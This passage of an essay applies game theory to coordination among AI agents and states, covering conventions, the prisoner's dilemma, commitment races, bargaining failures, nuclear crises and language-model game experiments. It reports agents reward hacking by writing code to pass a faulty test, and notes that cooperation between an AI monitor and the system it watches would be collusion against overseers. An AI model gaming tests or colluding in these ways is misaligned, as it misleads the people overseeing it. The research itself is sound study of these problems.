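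Another of their examples is simpler and more worrying. Alice can play 1 or 2. One kind of Bob matches her for 2 points a round as long as she always plays 1, but if she ever plays 2, he switches permanently to a safe action that earns 1 point a round. The other kind does the same with actions 1 and 2 swapped. Alice doesn't know which Bob she has, so the best she can do is toss a coin before the first round, which earns 1.5 points a round on average in the long run. Although the game repeats forever, a wrong first move rules out earning 2 points a round from then on. Loftin and Oliehoek accept that such strictness may seem unrealistic between cooperative partners, but think it reasonable that an agent might fall back on something safe when a partner behaves unexpectedly. A problem can therefore recur many times and still allow only one attempt, because the partner won't risk another.

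When interests partly conflict, a partner can also exploit an agent that adapts. In the version of the tunnel where going first is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1, A will learn to wait if B always drives straight in, because waiting is A's best choice each day. B then gets the 2 every morning. The better A is at learning, the sooner B benefits from refusing to wait. Sriraman and colleagues discuss earlier methods that train an agent to shape how its partner learns. These methods can lead both sides to a better convention in a cooperative game, but they aren't limited to that use.

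### Habits that form early

The first convention that works may not be a good one. Sriraman and colleagues compared other agents with their own in the matching game with unequal payoffs. Most of the other agents settled on the first option they shared with their partner, even when the partner could have followed them to a better one. Agents that learn from each other can also pick up behaviour their developers have forbidden.

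*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated by writing code to pass the faulty test. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated. Of those that had seen a record of only honest work, 4 percent did.

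Rejecting a cheat afterwards did not undo its effect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A teammate's warning in the team chat worked much better before the cheat had been accepted. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 percent if it had been accepted.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents could also succeed without matching each other, so this was not strictly a coordination problem. Still, the experiments show how strongly one early example can shape what an agent takes to be normal in a group.

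How long the habit lasted depended on what the agent remembered. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with no cheats in view, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an accepted label, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Starting agents afresh therefore seems to remove most of a bad habit. It would also remove whatever they had learned about their partners, which they would have to learn again unless somebody had written it down.

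## Cooperation between rivals who may never meet again

Few-shot learning requires meeting the same partner more than once. Other-Play and off-belief learning don't, but they assume that both agents receive the same reward. Unlike designers who share every reward, rivals may profit from breaking a learning rule they have agreed on.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a study of language models to which we will return, use these payoffs:

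| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. A training method that maximised the two players' total would make both agents cooperate, but then either designer could swap in an agent that defects and earn 3.

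Like fast learning, zero-shot methods can make an agent easy to exploit. If one make of car always waits for strangers at the tunnel, drivers who know this will never wait for it.

### How likely another round has to be

The usual remedy is the prospect of meeting again. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another one, and that both players cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If both keep to it, each expects

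2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later one:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so

δ ≥ 1/2.

Defecting gains a player one point now and loses one in each later round, so the threat of retaliation deters defection only if the players can expect at least one more round on average.

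The minimum δ rises with the payoff from defecting. If defecting against a cooperator earned 10 instead of 3, δ would have to be at least 8/9. Deterrence also depends on the victim still being able to carry out the threat. Even a high chance of another round would not deter a surprise attack that leaves the other side disarmed and unable to retaliate.

Even above the threshold, repetition only makes cooperation possible. Suppose δ is 0.8, which means five rounds on average, and each player chooses between grim trigger and always defecting. Their expected totals are:

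| | B uses grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **A always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

Repetition has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, which is a coordination problem. It is an equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger, but also for both to always defect. A should risk grim trigger only if B is at least 25 percent likely to use it too. The players have to solve this problem in the first round, before they have seen each other act.

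### When everyone knows which round is the last

If the players know there will be exactly ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in the tenth, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. To avoid this, Tewolde and colleagues decided at random after every round whether to play another.

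The argument works only if each player trusts the other to follow it all the way back, and people often don't. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the final round, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). In Affonso's ten-round games with 25 language models, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round, stayed above 54 percent through the ninth, and never cooperated in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all.

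A partner who watched Gemini 3 Pro for nine rounds would have learned nothing useful about how it would act in the tenth. This is a serious problem for any high-stakes encounter that the parties can recognise as their last, because good behaviour in rehearsals may depend on more rehearsals to come. Known end dates also matter in simulated conflicts (*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, 2026). Experience with one model may not carry over to its successor either. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 percent over a few generations. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently again.

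### Reputation, mediators and contracts

A reputation system can encourage two players to cooperate even if they will never meet again, because later partners can look up a defection and refuse to cooperate with the player responsible. This works only if somebody already keeps accurate records, players cannot escape a bad record by changing their names, and they expect to need partners in future.

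For reputation to deter betrayal, enough future partners must also hear about it. Suppose partners defect against a betrayer if they have heard about the betrayal and cooperate otherwise. A betrayer who keeps defecting then earns 1 against each informed partner and 3 against each uninformed one. If half the partners have heard, the betrayer averages 2, the same as an honest player, so reputation doesn't deter betrayal however long the future is. If three quarters have heard, the betrayer averages 1.5, and reputation deters betrayal only if δ is at least 2/3.

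A player's record can also be misleading. A player who defected last time may have been exploiting an honest partner or punishing a cheat, and others can't tell which without knowing the partner's record too. In theory, this extra information helps because it lets players punish those who never punish anyone.

A mediator can do without a future altogether. It is a third party that acts for any player who chooses to delegate, following a plan that everyone has seen. For the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is:

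1. If both players delegate, cooperate for both.
2. If only one delegates, defect for that player.

If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating too. If A stays out, the mediator defects for B and A can get at most 1. If B stays out, delegating gives A the same result as defecting would. So A never loses by delegating and may gain. The mediator makes the move itself, whereas the traffic light at the tunnel only signaled to drivers, so a player who has delegated can't then cheat. Both sides have to trust the mediator to follow its plan, and it needs real control over their actions. Countries might let a third party guard a border strip, but few would give one control of their missiles.

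A contract instead changes the payoffs. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that player 1.5 points. The cells in which only one player defects then become 1.5 each:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A contract with a large enough penalty for defecting makes cooperating better whatever the other player does. To enforce it, the players need something of value to transfer, a way to establish who did what, and a court or similar body that can collect. Agreements between AI developers would need much the same. Contracts are weakest when failure is irreversible, because nobody can collect damages from a party that has destroyed the court or compensate a victim who no longer exists.

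Under the four conditions for a decisive first encounter, all of these arrangements count as prior agreements. They let strangers cooperate on the first attempt only if someone has set them up beforehand and both sides know about them.

### Programs that read each other's code

Software offers another route to cooperation, because a program's code can show a rival exactly how it will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which two players each submit a program, and each program receives the other's code as input before choosing an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

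The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it get 2 each. If one of them switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by McAfee.

Cooperating only with exact copies of oneself is too fragile for strangers to rely on. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Two developers would have to agree on the text down to the last character.

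*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) showed that programs can instead cooperate by proving things about each other. A version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", works like this:

1. Read the opponent's code.
2. Search through all proofs up to some length *k* for one showing that the opponent will cooperate with this program.
3. Cooperate if there is one, and defect otherwise.

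Nobody can exploit this program as long as the proof system never proves anything false. Its behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious, since each program's choice depends on the other's. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, both programs would find it and cooperate. The proof system can prove this conditional statement. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a system able to prove a statement of this kind can also prove its conclusion, which here is that both cooperate. So the proof exists, and if *k* is large enough, both programs find it and cooperate.

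Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into a form that a computer can check and extended it to programs that have only partial information about each other, such as which company made them. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible. They see this partly as a danger. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, cooperation between the two is collusion that harms their human overseers.

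Real AI systems are harder to read than these small programs because nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and prove what it will do. But a language model can write a short program to act on its behalf. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models understand such programs. It showed them 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperator for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models probably do better, but misreading one program in eight is too often when there is only one attempt. The players must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will run.

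Nor does perfect reading guarantee agreement. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants booking a meeting for their employers:

| | B picks slot 1 | B picks slot 2 | B picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A picks slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A picks slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

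If A's employer expects B to give way to a firm demand, the best program to submit is "always slot 1". B's employer may reason the same way and submit "always slot 2". Each program can read the other, but neither is written to respond to what it reads, so the meeting doesn't happen.

### What language models do with these mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest with another, and the traveller's dilemma, in which a player gains by undercutting the other's price. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model had to maximise its own points, and the researchers tried every combination of models, which produced more than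 50,000 decisions.

With repetition or reputation, each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, every model proposed a plan, the models voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning plan. The table shows the share of the possible gain the models achieved, from 0 percent if all defected to 100 percent if all cooperated. For the last column, the researchers simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned most.

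| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, plus records of earlier partners | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms (for reputation, the proof covers the version with fuller records), so the differences in results come from how well the models used them. Reputation did worst. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record, and the extra information in the fuller records, which should help in theory, made the results worse. Contracts did best, partly because the whole group needed only one good proposal and the models usually voted for it.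 GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate to a mediator even when doing so was clearly in their interest.

For a first encounter, the middle column matters more than the last one. The near-perfect scores in the last column come after many rounds of users abandoning models that did badly, and parties who meet once can't go through that selection. Even the middle column may overstate how well mediators and contracts would work. The experimenters guaranteed that every mediator followed its plan and every payment arrived, and ensuring this is most of the problem in real life.

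GT-HarmBench, a 2026 benchmark, uses higher-stakes situations. It turns 2,009 scenarios from a repository of AI risks, including arms races and election manipulation, into games in which two players each have two choices. Fifteen models played both sides and reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice. The rate was 80 percent in Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, but only 44 percent in prisoner's dilemmas.

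Even 44 percent is much more cooperation than Tewolde and colleagues saw without a mechanism, when every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. The difference may be due to the setup, since Tewolde's models were told to maximise their own points, while those in GT-HarmBench read a story and played against themselves. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories led the models to choose equilibrium play more often and the best joint outcome less often. Rewording also changed how models played Cat and Dog.

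Adding a sentence to the prompt about a mediator, a contract with penalties, or side payments raised the rate of best outcomes by 14 to 18 percentage points. This shows only how models respond to being told that such an institution exists, and an adversary could tell them so falsely.

### Racing to commit

Contracts and readable programs work because they let a party bind itself, but the same ability can make conflict worse. In the earlier tunnel example, the driver who goes first gets 2, the one who waits gets 1, and each gets −10 if they crash. If A visibly disables its brakes, B's best choice is to wait, and A gets the 2. B could do the same to A, so each wants to commit before the other does. If both disable their brakes before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

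The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, gives an AI version in its research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has locked in. Both may commit during that delay, leaving them stuck with demands that total 120 percent.

A commitment race also encourages haste. A party that stops to consider what would be fair may find that its rival has already committed, so it is tempted to commit before it understands the situation well. Even well-intentioned systems face this danger, because two of them might each commit to punishing unfair demands but disagree about what is unfair. And since a commitment works by removing the room to adapt, the race can leave the parties with only one attempt at settling a dispute they had plenty of time to discuss.

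It isn't clear how common such races would be. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, who usually care about their reputations and find it hard to commit themselves completely. Software could make such commitments easier.

One proposed response to bullying is to accept unfair demands sometimes, but rarely enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose two parties have $10 to divide, B thinks $5 each is fair, and A demands $6. If B always gives in, A gains by demanding more. If B accepts with a probability just below 5/6, A can expect slightly less than $5 and would do better to ask for $5. For this to work, A has to know B's policy before committing to a demand, and the parties need similar ideas of fairness. If A sincerely believes that $6 is fair, they will fail to agree about one time in six, which might be tolerable over $10 but would be far too often if failure meant war.

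Another proposal is a compulsory delay, in which parties announce non-binding commitments, wait for a fixed period, and then confirm or withdraw them after seeing the others'. This would reveal the conflict between the two demands for 60 percent before either became binding. However, everyone has to adopt the protocol in advance, it does nothing about secret commitments, and the parties may race to confirm first instead. Nobody seems to have a complete solution. The online post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) now includes an April 2025 note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in its argument. The note leaves only the hope that the method would stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

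### Safe Pareto improvements

A more modest approach is to leave the bargaining unchanged and make its failure less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call such a change "safe" if it is an improvement however the parties would have bargained without it, so nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

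Their example has two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or not. Having an army is always better than not having one, so by default both raise one, and if both also demand the desert they go to war. Now suppose the countries give new instructions. The representatives may not raise armies, but must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. To them the game looks exactly as it did before, so they should play it in the same way. The countries' real payoffs are different:

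| What the representatives do | By default | Under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 |
| One demands, the other refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that war no longer happens, and neither country has given up any bargaining power. Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, because an army facing an unarmed rival would take everything.

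Two AI systems might do something similar by agreeing to bargain as they otherwise would but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues built the idea into programs that read each other's code. Each program contains an ordinary bargaining strategy and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. The programs work out what their ordinary strategies would do, and if both rules give the same replacement, they play that instead. In the scheduling example, both rules might turn any clash into slot 3, so the stubborn assistants would get 1 point each instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player will want to be open to renegotiation at least as far as the worst result it could get from any efficient deal. In this example, that is the 1 point each would get by giving in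 completely.

These improvements aren't always available. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) searched for them in 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs, using eight kinds of agreement. The share of games with an improvement ranged from 6 to 46 percent, depending on the kind of agreement. The highest figure required the players to be able to pay each other, and in 71 percent of the games with an improvement of that kind, only one player could gain. Random games may be a poor guide to real disputes, where disasters like war leave more room for improvement.

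The parties also have to agree on the same improvement. If several exist and each side prefers a different one, they face a new bargaining problem, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld found was generally harder when payments were allowed. An improvement can also create a moral hazard, because a country that no longer fears war may demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants each side to be able to show that its demands haven't grown, but it regards how to define and verify this as an open question. DiGiovanni's result assumes that each program can check exactly how the others would have responded in other circumstances, which is much more than anyone can now do with a large AI system.

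Timing may be the hardest part. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems would probably use these improvements if they could, but worries that early systems or their developers will accidentally rule them out. For example, a system that has already committed to fighting over any rejected demand can't later agree to a simulated war, even if both sides would prefer it.

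## Crises between states

Governments in a crisis can seldom rely on the mediators, enforceable contracts or readable code that help rival programs cooperate. So they bargain, and sometimes end up at war, even though both sides knew beforehand that they would suffer losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them from first agreeing to a settlement that both would prefer to fighting.

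### Why there is always a deal to miss

In one of Fearon's illustrations, two states divide $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war.

More generally, count everything in dispute as 1. Let *p* be A's chance of winning a war, and let *a* and *b* be what the war would cost A and B. Both sides prefer a split that gives A a share *x* to fighting when

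*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to war. It exists whenever war would do any harm, and it widens as the harm grows. Because each side wants a different split within the range, a crisis is a mixed-motive problem like the one facing the two diners, but with far more than two options.

The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because governments can add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. That leaves two main reasons why a rational government might fail to reach the deal: the other side has secrets and a motive to lie about them, or nobody can enforce the promises the deal needs.

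### A demand worth the risk

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and suffer losses of 0.1. A doesn't know how large B's losses would be, but there is a 60 percent chance of 0.3 and a 40 percent chance of 0.1. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Fighting is worth 0.4 to B, minus its losses, so B will let A have up to 0.9 if its losses would be high but only 0.7 if they would be low.

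| A demands | If B's cost is 0.3 | If B's cost is 0.1 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | B accepts, A gets 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | B fights, A gets 0.5 | 0.74 |

The bolder demand is worth more on average, so A makes it and accepts a 40 percent risk of war. If war comes, A ends up 0.2 worse off than with the safe demand and B ends up no better off, even though neither miscalculated.

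A would stop gambling if war did it damage worth 0.2 or more. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, which helps explain why nuclear powers are careful with each other. But even if war did A damage worth ten times everything in dispute, A would still gain by demanding 0.9 whenever the risk of war was below about 1.9 percent. At a risk of 1.9 percent per crisis, the chance of at least one war in fifty crises is 62 percent.

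A can't learn how much B would suffer in a war just by asking. If B would suffer a lot, it gains by pretending otherwise, because A would then demand 0.7 instead of 0.9. A knows this and ignores the answer. Fearon proved that in a model of this kind, talk alone doesn't change the risk of war, at least if A doesn't choose its demand at random. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

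B can be more convincing if it does something a less determined government would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops. But such a step is often convincing because it raises the risk of war. Secrets about strength are even harder to share. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the odds of winning at about even, while the Russians were almost certain they would win. Japan could hardly correct them, since Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and a convincing explanation would have revealed its plan of attack.

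### Promises nobody can enforce

The second reason for war applies even when neither side has secrets. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

States could face this problem if striking first gave a large enough advantage. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, and war would do each side 0.1 in damage. A wins 75 percent of the time if it strikes first and 45 percent of the time if B does. A can then expect 0.65 from a surprise attack and B can expect 0.45. Those add up to more than 1, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon thinks such pure cases are rare. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with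 the same weapons. A first-strike advantage more plausibly narrows the range of workable deals and so makes other problems harder to solve.

A change in the balance of power causes a similar difficulty. Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war against B this year and an 80 percent chance from next year on. The winner keeps everything in dispute for good, and fighting reduces B's payoff by 1. Owning everything is worth 1 a year, and both sides value each year at 90 percent of the year before, so owning it for ever is worth 10. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If B waits, a stronger A will leave it only a tenth each year, so even if A gives up everything this year, B gets only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Both would prefer an even split for ever, but B attacks because A can't commit to keeping that split once it is stronger.

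*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to states racing to build artificial superintelligence, and emphasizes the second. A country that expects a rival to gain a permanent and overwhelming lead has B's motive in its strongest form. To attack, it would also have to believe that it could stop the rival, and that the rival was close enough to gaining that lead to justify a war now. One remedy is for the rising state to give away some of the source of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason.

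Unlike the problems above, the danger Schelling worried about is a coordination problem in the narrow sense. Neither side wants to attack unless it expects the other to. This is a stag hunt, and Fearon finds it far-fetched that two governments would fail to solve one by talking if coordination were their only problem. I am a little less confident, because Rubinstein's two players could never confirm enough messages to coordinate, and because a crisis may leave no time to talk.

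### Cuba, the false alarm and the four days in May

Three nuclear crises show how differently the four conditions for a decisive first encounter can apply.

| Condition | Cuba, 1962 | Soviet false alarm, 1983 | India and Pakistan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history with the partner | No | No | No |
| No room to adapt | Not for the leaders, but nearly so for some crews | Yes | Partly |
| No usable lesson or prior agreement | Mostly | Partly | Mainly for drones |
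| Irreversible failure | Yes | Yes | Only if the fighting turned nuclear |

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The two governments had been rivals since the 1940s, and their leaders, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev, had met in Vienna the year before. They also had time to deliberate, since thirteen days passed between the morning Kennedy saw the photographs and the day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy began with a naval blockade instead of an air strike, which left both men other options. But no direct line linked them, and one long letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Washington in full.

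On 27 October, American ships dropped small practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow a note explaining the signal, but the submarine's officers apparently never received it. One of them later said that the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before others calmed him down, though historians disagree about how close he came to firing. The meeting between the ships was much closer to a decisive first encounter than the crisis between their governments was, because the crews had no past dealings with each other, they had little time, and only the Americans knew what the signal meant.

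The false alarm of 26 September 1983 left even less time. A new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile in flight, then four more. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

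The Americans had done nothing and didn't know anything was happening, so they could not reassure anyone. The two countries already had a hotline and a 1971 agreement to tell each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, but neither was much use to an officer with minutes to decide. Petrov relied instead on his expectation that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new warning system, and ground radar showed nothing. Waiting was a fairly safe fallback for the Soviet Union as a whole, because its submarines could have retaliated even after a real attack.

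India and Pakistan could draw on much more recent history. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck what it said were terrorist sites there. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, Pakistan sent drones against military bases in 15 places that night. The next day India used drones against Pakistani radar sites, and Pakistan launched missiles and drones at 36 locations. The fighting ended on 10 May, after the two armies' heads of operations settled a ceasefire by telephone. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) mainly credits American diplomacy for ending it.

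*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (British American Security Information Council, 2026) draws on earlier crises to explain why this one stopped. In those crises, each side was confident that the other would not force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. Formal confidence-building measures and the two enemies' long familiarity with each other supported that belief. Their mutual restraint is close to what Lewis meant by a convention.

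The drones were less familiar. They let a government strike without risking a pilot, which could make a crisis safer by adding small steps between doing nothing and bombing. But they reduce what a government loses by fighting, and in the worked example a smaller loss makes the bolder demand more attractive. An attack that risks little is also weak evidence of the attacker's determination. The defender may struggle to tell whether drones over a radar site are the whole attack or preparation for something worse.

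A strike on the Nur Khan air base shows how such a misreading could happen. The base is close to Pakistan's capital and just over a mile from the body that plans the use of its nuclear weapons. Pakistan therefore had to consider whether the strike was the start of an attack on its nuclear command, though India may have meant to hit an airfield. In a report carried by BusinessWorld, the political scientist Christopher Clary said that Pakistan may have seen the attack as more dangerous than India intended. Pakistan's foreign minister said that it left "no option but to retaliate".

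### Do crises repeat?

The same states keep having crises with each other, so in one respect a nuclear crisis is not the one-time problem that people often describe. Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz, who study these "enduring rivalries", counted pairs of states with at least six military disputes over twenty years or more. Such pairs are a small minority of those that ever threaten each other with force, but they account for around half of the wars since 1816.

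Research on recurrent crises suggests that they become more dangerous as the same rivals repeat them, the opposite of what we would expect if governments improved with practice. In 1983 Russell Leng followed evenly matched pairs of states through three successive crises each, and found that a government that had fared badly in one crisis tended to bargain harder in the next. Michael Colaresi and William Thompson reported in 2002 that the danger of war between rivals grew as crises accumulated. The loser of a crisis may learn that it was too soft, while the winner may learn that pressure works. Some pairs may also have worse quarrels, which would produce both more crises and more wars. Still, these findings are a reason not to assume that a second attempt is easier than the first.

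India's military responses to attacks it blamed on Pakistan have grown since 2016. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* lists raids across the line dividing Kashmir in 2016, an airstrike on undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and much wider attacks in 2025. It links them to the stability-instability paradox, the idea that when both sides are confident a conflict won't turn nuclear, they feel freer to fight below that level. Each crisis that ends without disaster can strengthen that confidence, whether it ended through skill or luck. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* predicts that the targets chosen in 2025 will influence military planning for the next conflict, and that there will be more political pressure to react quickly to the next terrorist attack.

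People have long disputed whether a government's conduct in one crisis affects what others expect of it in the next. Many leaders have believed that it does. Fearon notes that people sometimes explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to avoid looking weak elsewhere, and that a small nation such as Finland may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue. Theory partly supports this belief. A state that repeatedly meets others in similar enough situations has something to lose by bluffing, so its words can carry information.

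Sceptics looked at what leaders said to each other in private. In a 1996 book on the crises before the First World War, Jonathan Mercer argued that governments attribute an enemy's firmness to its character but its retreats to its circumstances, so a state that backs down once doesn't earn a reputation for weakness among its enemies. Daryl Press argued in 2005 that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests. Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and let them pass, yet American officials kept taking Soviet threats seriously as Soviet power grew.

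Statistical work has since supported the view that reputation matters. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were noticeably more likely to face new challenges. This evidence has an advantage over case studies of crises. If a reputation for firmness works, it deters challengers and prevents crises, so studying only crises misses most of the cases in which reputation mattered. But states that back down may also be weak in ways that the data don't capture. The most reasonable reading is that past conduct matters somewhat between the same rivals over the same issue, and much less when the opponent or the dispute is new.

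A shared past helps two states coordinate only if they interpret it the same way. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) compares Indian and Pakistani accounts of the 2025 crisis and discusses how their differences could affect the next one. If each government believes it won, each may expect the other to give way sooner next time, and so neither may yield.

The record also contains only crises that everyone survived. Payne (2026) suggests in *AI Arms and Influence* that eighty years without nuclear use in war may partly reflect this survivorship bias, and that the norm against using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks. Rivals that have survived six crises have learned only about surviving crises of that severity.

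### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models can include coordination failures, since a simulated war harms nobody. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, two copies of the same model chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. A player did best by attacking a passive opponent, second best if there was peace, worse if both attacked, and worst if attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate later, which makes the players a little like Fearon's gunslingers. Four models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, played each version of the game 20 times.

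| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, told that there are ten periods | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents with public messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

In the basic version, 29 games got through the first period, and only one of those later ended in an attack. The danger was therefore almost entirely in the first move, before either agent knew anything about how the other would act. The later peace reflected differences between the models, not learning from experience. Sonnet never attacked, whereas the other three models together attacked in 87 percent of their games, usually on the first move.

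Telling the agents that the game would last ten periods made every game end in an attack, including all of Sonnet's. Cooperation unravelled backward from the known last round, and most agents attacked before that round.

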